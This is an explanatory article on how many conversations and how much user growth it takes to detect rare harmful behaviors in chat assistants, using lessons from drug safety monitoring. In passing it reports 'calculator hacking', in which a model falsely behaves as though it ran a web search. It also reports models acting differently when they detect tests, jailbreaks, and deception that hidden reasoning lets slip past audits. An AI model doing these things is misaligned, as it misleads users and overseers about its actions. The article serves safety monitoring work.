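# How fast deployment scale surfaces rare harmful behaviors in AI systems

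## Why do some harmful behaviors appear only after release, and what can drug safety teach about them?

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, test each new model for harmful behavior before releasing it. Some harmful behaviors still appear only after release, mainly because the public uses the model far more than testers do. An evaluation (a set of test prompts whose answers a person or a program scores) may cover thousands of examples, while a released model may process billions of queries a day, according to Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*. A behavior that occurs once in a million conversations will probably not appear during testing, but it can occur many times a day after release.

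Since the 1960s, makers and regulators of medicines have studied how long a harm missed in testing goes unnoticed after release, and how many people it reaches first. They face this problem because a drug trial, like the testing of an AI system before release, is tiny compared with later use.

Bigger tests would help, but size is only part of the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, gives three other reasons why tests are poor at predicting how often a model will misbehave in use. Test sets leave out many of the things people do with a model. Test designers often pick prompts for being difficult or provocative, so the mix is unlike ordinary use. And models can often distinguish tests from real use, and may behave differently when they do. When asked to classify transcripts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2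 labeled at least 98.9% of those from each kind of standard evaluation as tests, compared with about 5% of real ChatGPT conversations. Replaying real conversations through a new model eases all three problems, but a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is still unlikely to turn up in a sample of 1 million.

### From first occurrence to response

When people say that a flaw "surfaced" on a certain date, they may mean any of four moments. The *first occurrence* is the first conversation that contains the behavior, whether or not anyone notices. The *first record* is made when a user, an employee or an automated checker identifies one instance and records it somewhere that people search for patterns. *Detection* is when someone recognizes that the recorded instances form a pattern. The *response* is what the developer then does to stop the behavior or make it rarer, and the time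 from detection to response is the response delay, D.

Suppose an assistant recommends a dangerous dose of a heart medicine once in every million conversations, and holds 500 million conversations a day. The first instance will probably occur within minutes of release, and about 500 will follow every day. If one instance in a thousand is recorded where someone will see it, the first record will appear after about two days. If nobody notices a pattern until there are five records, detection will take about ten days, and about 5,000 instances will have occurred by then. If the repair takes three more days, about 1,500 more will occur.

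A few quantities carry this arithmetic. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which the behavior could have occurred, here counted in conversations. The *rate*, p, is the chance that one conversation contains the behavior. The *recording probability*, s, is the chance that someone notices one occurrence and records it where people look for patterns. With u users who each have q conversations a day, the expected numbers are:

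- occurrences per day = u × q × p
- records per day = u × q × p × s

Halving s delays the records exactly as much as halving p does, and s is usually the harder of the two to estimate.

### A rate of what?

The same behavior can look negligible or fairly common depending on the unit used to measure it. A person who has five conversations a day has a 5 in a million chance of meeting the one-in-a-million behavior on a given day, and about a 1 in 550 chance over a year. Across all of the company's conversations, the behavior occurs daily.

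Real figures also show a higher rate per user than per message. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how often users show signs of distress. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of users active in a given week. Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT appeared in 0.03% of messages and among 0.15% of users. These are rates of a condition in users, not of misbehavior by the model. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's chief executive, as cited in Raicu's *About chatbot psychosis*, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week.

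Converting between per-message and per-user rates requires knowing how the messages are distributed among users. If they were spread evenly over all users, the per-user rate would be roughly the per-message rate times the number of messages a person sends in a week. If a few people send most of them, the gap between the two rates is smaller. OpenAI's two figures on suicide also measure slightly different things. The user figure, 0.15%, counts explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure, 0.05%, also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts.

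Choosing what to count as exposure matters as much. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. If a failure occurs only in very long conversations, dividing its count by all conversations gives a tiny rate that badly understates the risk to people who have the long ones. Sometimes a single conversation is too small a unit. In a later post on recognizing context, OpenAI describes risks that become clear only over time, from signals in otherwise ordinary conversations.

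### How medicine came to keep watch after approval

Doctors wrote to journals about suspected drug deaths in the nineteenth century, but organized surveillance began after thalidomide. The German company Chemie Grünenthal released this sedative in the late 1950s, and doctors soon gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that the drug was sold in 46 countries, advertised as completely safe, and harmed more than 10,000 children. A more recent review, *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*, puts the number at about 12,000.

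The four moments were years apart in this case. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* dates the first documented limb malformation after exposure to 1956 and counts about 3,000 reported cases worldwide over the next five years. Records therefore existed, but detection came only in 1961, when two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia, independently connected the malformations with the drug. McBride reported in a letter to *The Lancet* that malformations, normally found in about 1.5% of babies, occurred in as many as 20% of babies whose mothers took thalidomide in pregnancy. The response was faster, with the drug leaving the British market in November 1961 and most others by 1962.

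Thalidomide also shows how much the rate of harm depends on who counts as exposed. Vargesson places the dangerous period between about day 20 and day 36 after fertilization, and use before or after it is thought to cause no damage. The rate of harm was therefore far lower among everyone who took the drug as a sedative than among pregnant women who took it, and it was highest among those who took it during that period of about two weeks.

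Reporting afterwards became systematic and regulated, as Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues (2018) recount in *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*. Britain set up its Yellow Card Scheme in 1964 to give early warning of hazards. By 2014 it was receiving around 25,000 reports a year, according to *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum*, a statement from the MHRA, the British medicines regulator. Ten countries began pooling their reports through the World Health Organization in 1968 because combined data can reveal patterns too faint to see in one country's reports, according to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*.

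Drugs still need monitoring after release, even though trials have become stricter. Researchers design most trials to detect benefits, and few are large enough to reveal rare harms. As Onakpoya explains in *Rare adverse events in clinical trials*, a trial needs about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a reaction that affects 1 patient in 1,000.

The system's basic data are *spontaneous reports*. FDA's *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data* (2026), the current American guidance, defines a spontaneous report as a direct communication from a health professional or consumer to a company, regulator or similar body that describes a suspected harm in someone who took a medicine. The definition excludes reports gathered by an organized study or survey. Before a company can submit a case to a regulator, it needs an event, a suspect product, an identifiable patient and an identifiable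 reporter.

A harm is recorded only if someone connects it with the drug and then reports it. Many people never do, and *Pharmacovigilance*, a review of the system in Oman, lists under-reporting among the method's known limits. The probability that a harm is reported also changes over time. News coverage or a lawsuit can prompt many reports at once, which the FDA guidance still classes as spontaneous, so a rising count may mean more harm or only more attention.

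### Carrying the methods over to AI

The medical informatician Peter Embí proposed the word "algorithmovigilance" in 2021, modeled on "pharmacovigilance", the monitoring of medicines for harm. *Enabling Effectiveness, Safety, and Equity via Algorithmovigilance* (Embí, 2024) defines it as the methods for evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in health care. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) takes five practices from drug safety and gives each a counterpart for AI.

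| Practice | For medicines | Proposed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation after approval | Studies in larger and more varied populations; periodic safety reports | Retesting on data from other times, hospitals and settings; study of the effect on staff and patients |
| Case reporting | Patients, carers, clinicians and manufacturers send reports | Anyone in contact with the system reports, giving its version and the events before the error |
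| Standard terms | A shared medical dictionary for side effects | Shared terms for data, models and evaluation |
| Finding the cause | Stop the drug, or give it again, and see what happens | Reproduce the error; test which component produced it |
| Publication | Labels that list side effects by seriousness and frequency | A similar document for each system, and a public database |

Case reporting has the most direct effect on time to detection. Balendran and colleagues observe that current reports on AI errors are mostly automatic logs, which are hard to interpret and may omit the circumstances in which the error caused harm. A nurse who saw what happened can describe those circumstances if she has somewhere to report them.

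A label giving the frequency of a chat assistant's harmful behaviors would have to state whether it counts conversations or people. On European drug labels, a side effect is "very rare" if it affects fewer than 1 patient in 10,000, and "uncommon" if it affects between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. A behavior that occurs in one in a million conversations is very rare when counted per conversation. But someone who has five conversations a day has about a 1 in 550 chance of encountering it within a year, which makes it uncommon when counted per person.

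Balendran and colleagues propose the scheme but do not test it or estimate how much sooner it would help anyone detect problems. Most of their examples are clinical tools in hospitals, though they say the ideas apply beyond health care. A general-purpose assistant with a billion users is a harder case and differs in several ways.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

In some ways, AI developers are far better placed than drug regulators. Regulators have no record of every dose patients take, so they must partly guess how much use lies behind the reports of harm they receive. A company that runs a model on its own computers can count the conversations and search them directly for the behavior. Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, using an automated grader to label misbehavior. But their sample included only users who allow OpenAI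 to use their data for improving models, and it excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from other companies' software. A developer that publishes a model for others to run on their own machines normally has no logs of those conversations.

A stored conversation also doesn't count as a record in the sense used here, or add to s, until a person or program examines it for the behavior in question. Even then, the log contains exactly what the model wrote but usually not what the user did afterward, such as whether they took a dose the model suggested. Drug reports have a different gap, because they describe an injury whose cause is uncertain.

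Developers can also replay a failed conversation thousands of times to measure how often the bad answer returns, whereas giving a patient a suspect drug again risks a second injury. Replays are imperfect, however. Williams and colleagues tracked "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. From replays, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the rate in real use was 35.2. They attribute most of the gap to differences between the replay setup and the live product. Accurate replay is harder when a model works with outside files and services, because these may have changed since the original run.

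AI systems are also inherently easier to update than drugs, according to Balendran and colleagues, and a developer that hosts its own model can restore an earlier version for all users within days of deciding to. The repair may be only partial. OpenAI's changes of October 2025 cut undesired responses in conversations about mental health and emotional reliance by an estimated 65% to 80%, which leaves 20% to 35% of them.

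One disadvantage is that an AI product keeps changing. Thalidomide was the same molecule in 1961 as in 1957, so every year of use added to the evidence about it. The four releases that Williams and colleagues studied all came out between August 2025 and March 2026, and calculator hacking first appeared in one of them, GPT-5.1. Millions of uneventful conversations with the previous version provided no evidence about this flaw, because that version did not have it. For the typical category of misbehavior, rates varied even more within a release than from one release to the next. Part of the variation within a release may come from changes to the standing instructions that OpenAI gives the model, in which case even a single version is not a fixed product.

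Some AI users also look for failures on purpose, trying one "jailbreak" (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards) after another, whereas patients do not look for the dose that will hurt them. Anthropic gives the example of a technique that fails in thousands of test attempts but works after a million in real use. For such behavior, p rises as people learn what works, so it is not a fixed property of the model. The recording probability probably falls, since someone who wanted the forbidden answer has little reason to report getting it.

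Finally, a medicine spreads slowly because doctors and national regulators each make separate decisions about it. This protected some people from thalidomide. The United States did not approve the drug during the years it was causing harm elsewhere, because one reviewer, Frances Kelsey, doubted its safety. A new version of a hosted model reaches all its users at once unless the developer staggers the release, so any flaw in it can affect them from the first day. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had passed that number by July 2026. Having everyone on the same version does help once a flaw appears, because one user's report is evidence about the model all the others are using, and a repair reaches them together.

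## How many conversations must pass before a rare behavior is likely to be seen?

Suppose testers hold n conversations with a model and never see a certain harmful behavior. If the behavior has the same chance p of occurring in every conversation, and no conversation affects another, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high rate makes a long clean run unlikely, so the run is evidence against high rates. The usual cutoff is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

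(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3.

This result, the *rule of three*, has two readings:

- After n trials without the event, we can be 95% confident that its rate is at most 3/n.
- To have a 95% chance of seeing an event of rate p at least once, we need about 3/p trials.

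By the second reading, a one-in-a-million behavior takes about 3 million conversations to find, and a one-in-10-million behavior takes 30 million.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations. None of the series included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Yet the true risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 according to the most reassuring series, which corresponds to about 750 operations, and 12 in 100 according to the least reassuring, which corresponds to about 25.

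The 3/n approximation is poor when n is small. For three trials it gives an upper bound of 100%, while the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives 63%. Eypasch and colleagues recommend it only above 30 trials. In *Letters to the Editor* (Browne and Eddings, 2002), Browne calculates that 3/n is at least 20% too high below nine trials and about 2% too high at 80. At 10,000 trials the error is under 0.2%, so anyone testing a language model can ignore it. A bigger worry is that the formula assumes p is constant, the conversations are independent, and someone would recognize the behavior on seeing it.

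### What a clean test leaves open

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) is an international guideline on how many people should take a new drug before approval, if the drug is for long-term treatment of a non-life-threatening condition. The expected total is about 1,500 people. If none of them has a given reaction, the rule of three puts the reaction's rate at no more than 1 in 500. Under the guideline, trials are not expected to characterize reactions rarer than 1 in 1,000.

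Within that total, 300 to 600 patients should take the drug for six months and 100 for a year. According to the guideline, if none of the 100 has a serious reaction, the true one-year rate is probably no greater than 3%, which is 3/n again. The same trial program has a *detectable rate* (the lowest rate it would reveal with a stated probability) of 0.2% for immediate reactions and 3% for those that take a year to appear. Tests of a chat assistant have the same weakness. If only 100 of 10,000 test conversations are very long, finding no failures is still consistent with a 3% failure rate in very long conversations.

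Actual trial programs vary widely around the guideline's figure. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) examined 498 medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. The median number of people studied was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for medicines against rare diseases, which gives upper bounds of about 1 in 600 and 1 in 110. Vaccines, which go to healthy people, had a median of 9,772.

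If a test of 10,000 conversations finds no instance of a behavior, the behavior's rate is at most 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. At a billion conversations a day, a behavior with that rate would occur 300,000 times daily. To rule out a behavior that would occur once a day, with the same confidence, testers would need 3 billion conversations without an instance, which is equal to three days of public use.

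Under the rule of three, as Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) explain it in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, if an event does not occur among n patients, it is still quite possible to see three events among another n. Similarly, if a behavior does not appear in a test of 10,000 conversations, it could still occur three times in every 10,000 after deployment, which would make 300,000 occurrences in a day of a billion conversations.

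### An upper bound is not an estimate

The figure of 300,000 is the worst case that fits the test result, and the true number may be far lower or zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, illustrate the difference with an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An established contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate, but few radiologists would take that as their best guess of the new agent's rate.

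Analysts can use Bayesian statistics to include what they already know. They write down how plausible each rate seemed beforehand (the *prior*), then update it with the data. Jovanovic and Levy showed in *A Look at the Rule of Three* (1997) that if every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally plausible, the 95% bound becomes 3/(n + 1), almost the same as 3/n. If low rates seemed more plausible, it becomes 3/(n + b), where a larger b means a stronger expectation of safety.

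Winkler and colleagues think that family of priors is too narrow. For the new contrast agent, they assume an average rate equal to the old agent's and a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, their best estimate is 0.022% and their 95% upper bound is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

They also show that a deliberately cautious estimate can mislead when it is used in another calculation. A screening program had tested about 13,000 newborns for a rare metabolic disorder without one positive result when Smith's daughter tested positive. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% if the rule-of-three bound was used as the test's false-positive rate, but 5.3% with the estimate that the three researchers considered realistic. Overstating the false-positive rate made her positive result easier to dismiss. A developer would face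 the same problem when a monitor raises its first flag after a long period without any.

The previous version's record is the obvious prior for an AI model, but the rule-of-three bound, 3/n, is safer for flaws that first appear in a new version, such as calculator hacking. For categories they already track, Williams and colleagues use a mild correction, adding half an occurrence to the count and one conversation to the sample. With zero occurrences in 10,000 conversations, the estimate is then 5 in 100,000, a sixth of the rule-of-three bound.

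Adding bounds together exaggerates the danger further. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining probabilities from the rule makes the result more pessimistic than the 5% level implies. For example, suppose graders check 10,000 conversations for 20 kinds of misbehavior and find none. The bound for each kind is 3 in 10,000, so adding all 20 gives a total rate of 60 in 10,000. But because no conversation contained any of the 20 kinds, the bound on their combined rate is still 3 in 10,000.

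### When one occurrence is not enough

A reviewer may dismiss a single strange conversation as a fluke, so detection often requires several. When a behavior is rare and occurs independently across conversations, the number of occurrences in n conversations follows a Poisson distribution with an average of np. The chance of seeing none is e^(−np). The chance of seeing fewer than two is e^(−np) × (1 + np), which equals 5% when np = 4.7. The table lists the expected number of occurrences, np, needed for a 95% or 99.5% chance of seeing at least a given number.

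| Occurrences needed | Expected count for a 95% chance | Expected count for a 99.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 15.7 | 20.0 |

Dividing these figures by p gives the number of conversations needed. Seeing three occurrences of a one-in-a-million behavior therefore takes about 6.3 million conversations, only about twice as many as seeing the first.

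The middle column also gives upper bounds for tests in which the behavior occurred a few times. After one occurrence in n conversations, the 95% bound is 4.7/n, and after two it is 6.3/n. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) advises calculating these bounds from the exact binomial distribution, because the usual approximations are inaccurate for small counts.

The calculations so far assume that someone records every occurrence. If each occurrence has only a probability s of being recorded, the number of conversations needed for a 95% chance of at least one record rises from 3/p to 3/(ps). For a one-in-a-million behavior with one occurrence in a thousand recorded, that is 3 billion conversations. A 95% chance of at least five records requires 9.2 billion, although 5 billion would produce five on average.

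If a grader flags no occurrences of a behavior, that limits only the product ps, where p is the behavior's rate and s is the share of occurrences the grader catches. If the grader catches half of them, 10,000 conversations with none flagged are still consistent with a rate of 6 in 10,000. If s is unknown, the lack of flags could mean that the behavior is rare or that it is hard to notice. If the grader cannot detect a particular kind of behavior, s is zero for that kind, and checking more conversations will not help.

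**Repeated use by the same people.** One person's conversations resemble each other, so 20 conversations with one user reveal less than one conversation with each of 20 users. Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of conversations per user, and ρ measures how similar one user's conversations are with respect to the behavior, from 0 (no more similar than conversations from different users) to 1 (either all show the behavior or none do). Dividing n by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent conversations.

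If 500 users each contribute 20 conversations, none of which shows the behavior, and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The 10,000 conversations are then equivalent to about 3,450 independent ones. The upper bound on the behavior's rate rises from 3 to 8.7 in 10,000, or from 300,000 to 870,000 occurrences a day at a billion daily conversations. If ρ were 1, the sample would be equivalent to only 500 independent conversations, and the bound would be 60 in 10,000. The correction is rough for events this rare, because statisticians devised it for the precision of averages. Artificial tests have the same weakness when, for example, their 10,000 prompts are variations on 500 scenarios.

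### Harms that also happen without the model

The rule of three applies to events that would not happen otherwise, as Onakpoya notes in the case of drugs. One baby with the limb malformations typical of thalidomide is striking in a way that one heart attack in an elderly patient is not. If a harm occurs at a background rate b, investigators must show more cases than usual.

Among n conversations, the background produces about nb cases, and chance makes that number vary by roughly √(nb). The model adds np cases. For the addition to stand out, np must be several times √(nb), and solving for n gives

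n ≈ z² × b/p²

where z is the required multiple. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 95% chance of detection, z is about 3.3, so n is about 11b/p². The formula holds when b is much larger than p and investigators know b exactly. Because p is squared, a harm half as common needs four times the exposure, whereas without a background it needs only twice as much.

A background of 1 in 10,000 thus raises the exposure needed for a one-in-a-million harm from 3 million conversations to about 1.1 billion.

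Drug trials have the additional problem that b is usually unknown, so they need a comparison group, whose results also vary by chance. Beasley and Tamura, in *What We Know and Do Not Know by Conventional Statistical Standards*, consider a reaction that affects 1 patient in 1,000 on the drug and nobody else. Seeing one case takes about 3,000 patients. An 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference from placebo takes 7,905 patients in each group, which they call a practical impossibility in trials of psychiatric drugs. If 0.5% of patients had the same problem without the drug, the standard formula for comparing two proportions would require about 86,000 in each group.

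For AI, the size of the background depends on where the harm can be observed. If the harm is a dangerous dose that the model wrote in the transcript, there is no background to subtract. However, a grader's false positives can create one. Suppose a grader looking for a one-in-a-million behavior wrongly flags 1 conversation in 10,000. In 3 million conversations, it will flag about 300 harmless ones and perhaps three that contain the behavior. Detecting the behavior from the number of flags alone would take over a billion conversations, but a person can pick out the real cases by reading the 300 or so flagged conversations.

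Reading transcripts helps less when the harm happens to the user. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and many of them would do so whatever the assistant said. If an assistant caused such signs in one additional user per 100,000 each week, investigators using the formula would need to observe about 76 million users for a week to detect the increase. ChatGPT has more than enough users, but the increase would raise the total by only 1.4%, so investigators would need to know the normal rate to within about 1%. A change in the season, the news or the mix of users could easily shift that rate by more, and a larger sample would not remove the error.

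### OpenAI's threshold for unknown misbehavior

Williams and colleagues applied several of these extensions at once to misbehavior that nobody had yet described. They preregistered the hypothesis (H3) that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misalignment in ChatGPT use at or above a certain detectable rate. To test it, they audited about 700,000 real conversations from two weeks in March 2026, soon after the model's release.

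They calculated the rate as follows:

1. They assumed that the audit would find any new type of misbehavior that occurred at least 10 times in the sample.
2. They allowed for up to 10 new types, and for a 5% chance that any type above the threshold would fall short of 10 occurrences. Dividing the 5% equally gives each type a 0.5% chance of falling short. This is safe because the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances.
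3. They found the rate at which fewer than 10 occurrences would have a 0.5% chance. As the table above shows, the expected count must then be 20.0.
4. Dividing 20 by 700,000 gives 2.86 in 100,000.

The threshold is therefore 20/n, almost seven times the 3/n that would apply if one occurrence of one type were enough. Most of the increase comes from requiring 10 occurrences, which alone raises the expected count from 3.0 to 15.7. Allowing for 100 types instead of 10 would raise the threshold only slightly, to about 3.4 in 100,000.

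The audit found no new type, which is consistent with the prediction. At a billion conversations a day, a behavior just below the threshold could still occur more than 28,000 times a day. The study's rates are per assistant turn (one reply by the model), and its graders labeled only the last reply in each sampled conversation. If each reply carried the same independent risk, a behavior at the threshold would have about a 1 in 1,750 chance of appearing in a conversation with 20 replies.

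The weakest part of the calculation is the first assumption, that auditors find every type that occurs 10 times. Ten occurrences in 700,000 conversations is 1 in 70,000, and auditors must notice them and recognize them as something new. If they had a 10% chance of catching each occurrence independently, they would miss all 10 about 35% of the time. If they needed to catch 10 occurrences and caught half of those present, the threshold would double to 5.7 in 100,000.

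The evidence that the audit is this sensitive comes from one behavior, calculator hacking. A retrospective test on simulated conversations with GPT-5.1 showed that the audit would have found it before the model's release. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because calculator hacking was relatively common. At the rate later measured for GPT-5.4, it would occur about 250 times in a sample of 700,000, so finding it is weak evidence that the audit would find a behavior that occurs 10 times. They also note that detecting deceptive behavior often depends on the model revealing its intent in its written reasoning. If the model didn't reveal its intent, the audit could miss a deceptive behavior far more common than 2.86 in 100,000. OpenAI could partly measure the audit's sensitivity by planting 10 examples of an invented misbehavior among the 700,000 conversations, repeating this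 with other invented misbehaviors, and counting how often the audit finds them.

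## How does growth in users change the time to detection and the harm done first?

Finding a rare behavior takes a certain number of conversations, regardless of how fast people hold them. Growth in users changes how soon they reach that number. Maro's *Postmarket Sequential Database Surveillance of Medical Products* (2013), an MIT thesis on how soon American health databases could reveal the side effects of new medicines, makes the same distinction. Maro first calculates how much exposure a test needs ("information time"), then estimates how long patients will take to supply it ("calendar time").

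The same two steps work for an AI model. The waiting times in the example below are calculated from invented values of p, q and s, not measured on any product.

### From conversations to days

If conversations are independent, records of a behavior arrive at random at an average rate of s × p × q × u a day, a pattern that statisticians call a *Poisson process*. When the number of users changes over time, written u(t), the expected number of records by day T is spq times the area under the curve of users against time. As in the rule of three, a 95% chance of at least one record requires an expected number of 3:

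s × p × q × ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt = 3

With constant use the area is simply u × T, so

T = 3/(spqu)

Suppose a behavior occurs once in 10 million conversations, each user has one conversation a day, and someone records one occurrence in 1,000. It would then take 30 billion conversations to have a 95% chance of recording the behavior at least once. Ten million users would have that many conversations in 3,000 days, or more than eight years. With 100 million users it would take 300 days, and with a billion it would take 30.

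The behavior first occurs long before it is detected. Even with 10 million users, there is a 95% chance that it occurs within three days. Anthropic's forecasts, which extend up to a thousand times beyond the number of queries tested, concern whether a behavior will occur at all. In this example, most of the delay before detection comes after the first occurrence, while users encounter the behavior and nobody records it.

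### When the number of users grows

Suppose use starts at u₀ users and grows exponentially at a rate g per day. The area under the curve is then u₀ × (e^(gT) − 1)/g. Setting spq times this area equal to 3 and solving for T gives

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + 3g/(spq × u₀))

If the number of users doubles every 180 days, the growth rate g is ln(2)/180, or about 0.00385. Starting from 10 million users, the wait is about 657 days instead of 3,000. By then the product has more than 125 million users, and over half of the total exposure has come in the last 180 days.

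Growth may also be linear, with r new users added each day. Planning software for drug surveillance contains a function, *Define Exposure Accumulation Function* (2019), that models the number of people exposed in this way, as an initial number plus a constant rate multiplied by time. The area is u₀T + rT²/2, which gives

T = (√(u₀² + 6r/(spq)) − u₀)/r

If a product starts with 10 million users and adds 10 million every 180 days, the chance of a first record reaches 95% after about 875 days.

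| Use, starting at 10 million users | Wait if p is 1 in 10 million | Wait if p is 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3,000 days | 30,000 days |
| Adding 10 million every 180 days | 875 days | 3,111 days |
| Doubling every 180 days | 657 days | 1,236 days |

A behavior's rarity delays its detection much less when use is growing exponentially. A behavior one-tenth as common takes ten times as long to detect if use is constant, but when use doubles every 180 days, each further tenfold drop in frequency adds only about 600 days.

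No product can keep doubling its users. At this pace, 10 million users would grow to more than the world's population in under five years. Marketing researchers often use the Bass model instead, an S-shaped curve in which some people adopt a product independently and others copy them. Maro fitted it to the uptake of 22 new medicines. The equation for T works for any such curve because it depends only on the area under the curve, but a curve that levels off early may take a very long time to reach the required area.

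Maro used prescription records from Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people on low incomes, to simulate the monitoring of 40 medicines approved between 2004 and 2006. The simulation tested how many had enough users for investigators to detect that a drug multiplied a patient's risk of some illness by 2.5. On the most generous estimates of use, two years of data were enough for 30 of the 40 medicines if the illness normally occurred once per 100 patient-years, for 16 if it occurred once per 1,000, and for five if it occurred once per 10,000. At once per 100,000, nearly four years of data were not enough for any of them.

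These illnesses also occur without the drug, which raises the exposure needed. In *Impact of exposure accrual on sequential postmarket evaluations*, Maro and Brown (2011) likewise found that use may grow too slowly to reveal a raised relative risk of uncommon illnesses. But most of the products they studied were suitable for monitoring when the aim was to detect or rule out a given number of extra cases per patient.

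### How fast the use of ChatGPT has grown

Most of the public figures come from OpenAI's own statements, as reported in the press. Google's *AI has transformed the tech industry* puts ChatGPT above 500 million weekly users in early 2025, up from 200 million six months earlier. TechRadar's *Google should be worried* reports that prompts rose from about 1 billion a day in December 2024 to 2.5 billion roughly eight months later. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports that weekly users rose from 900 million in February 2026 to more than 1.2 billion by early December. Much of that rise seems to have happened over a short period. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying in an interview that ChatGPT had gone from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in two months.

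The doubling times in this table are calculations from those figures.

| Period | Measure | Change | Implied doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months to early 2025 | Weekly users | 200 million to 500 million | 4.5 months | Google |
| About eight months to mid-2025 | Prompts per day | 1 billion to 2.5 billion | 6 months | TechRadar |
| February to early December 2026 | Weekly users | 900 million to 1.2 billion | Almost 2 years | DoNews |
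| Two months in autumn 2026 | Users | 1 billion to 1.2 billion | 7.6 months | Schwartz |

The 180-day doubling in the worked example is therefore close to the growth in ChatGPT prompts during the first half of 2025, but too fast for most of 2026. User counts also differ in what they include. InternetUA's *OpenAI повідомила про рекордний рубіж у 1 мільярд активних користувачів* (2026) reports that the billion active users OpenAI announced in July 2026 include users of its coding agent, Codex, and of ChatGPT Work. It also relays American press reports that OpenAI had expected to pass a billion at the start of the year, before competition slowed its growth.

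Public figures on q are scarcer. ChatGPT handled 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, according to the marketing-software company Ahrefs, and had 700 million weekly users that year, according to Tech Digest. That is about 3.7 messages per user per day. If a typical conversation contains about four messages from the user, q is close to 1, as in the worked example, and ChatGPT would have handled 30 billion conversations about every seven weeks.

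Use per person is also rising. IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布其 AI 模型触达全球超 10 亿活跃用户和 200 万家企业* (2026) cites figures OpenAI published in July 2026, which show that users sent about 50% more messages a day six weeks after signing up than at the start. Exposure can therefore grow faster than the number of users, and keep growing for a while after sign-ups stop.

Growth in the total use of chat assistants does not help to find a flaw that only one of them has. Fortune (2026) cites estimates from the data company Apptopia that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in a year, while Google Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. Conversations with Gemini do not help to expose a flaw that is only in ChatGPT.

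### Harm before the first record

Growth shortens the wait, but it does not reduce the number of times the behavior occurs before anyone records it. If someone records each occurrence with probability s, independently of the others, the number of occurrences up to and including the first recorded one follows a geometric distribution, whose average is

1/s

In the worked example this is 1,000. The number of users does not appear in the formula, and neither does the growth rate. With 10 million users, the behavior occurs once a day and the average wait for a record is 1,000 days. With a billion users, it occurs 100 times a day and the average wait is 10 days. (The average wait is a third of the 95% wait.)

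The number of occurrences before the first record varies widely by chance. Half the time the first record comes within about 700 occurrences, but 5% of the time it takes more than about 3,000. If detection requires five records, the average is 5/s, or 5,000 occurrences. This is why about 5,000 people in the earlier example received the dangerous heart-medicine dose before anyone saw a pattern.

The 1,000 occurrences don't depend on the rate p either. If a behavior is ten times rarer, the same 1,000 are spread over ten times as many conversations. Spreading them more widely does help each user. With 10 million users, 1,000 occurrences amount to one for every 10,000 people, and with a billion users, one for every million. A person deciding whether to use the product should care about that ratio, but a developer or regulator counting victims should care about the total.

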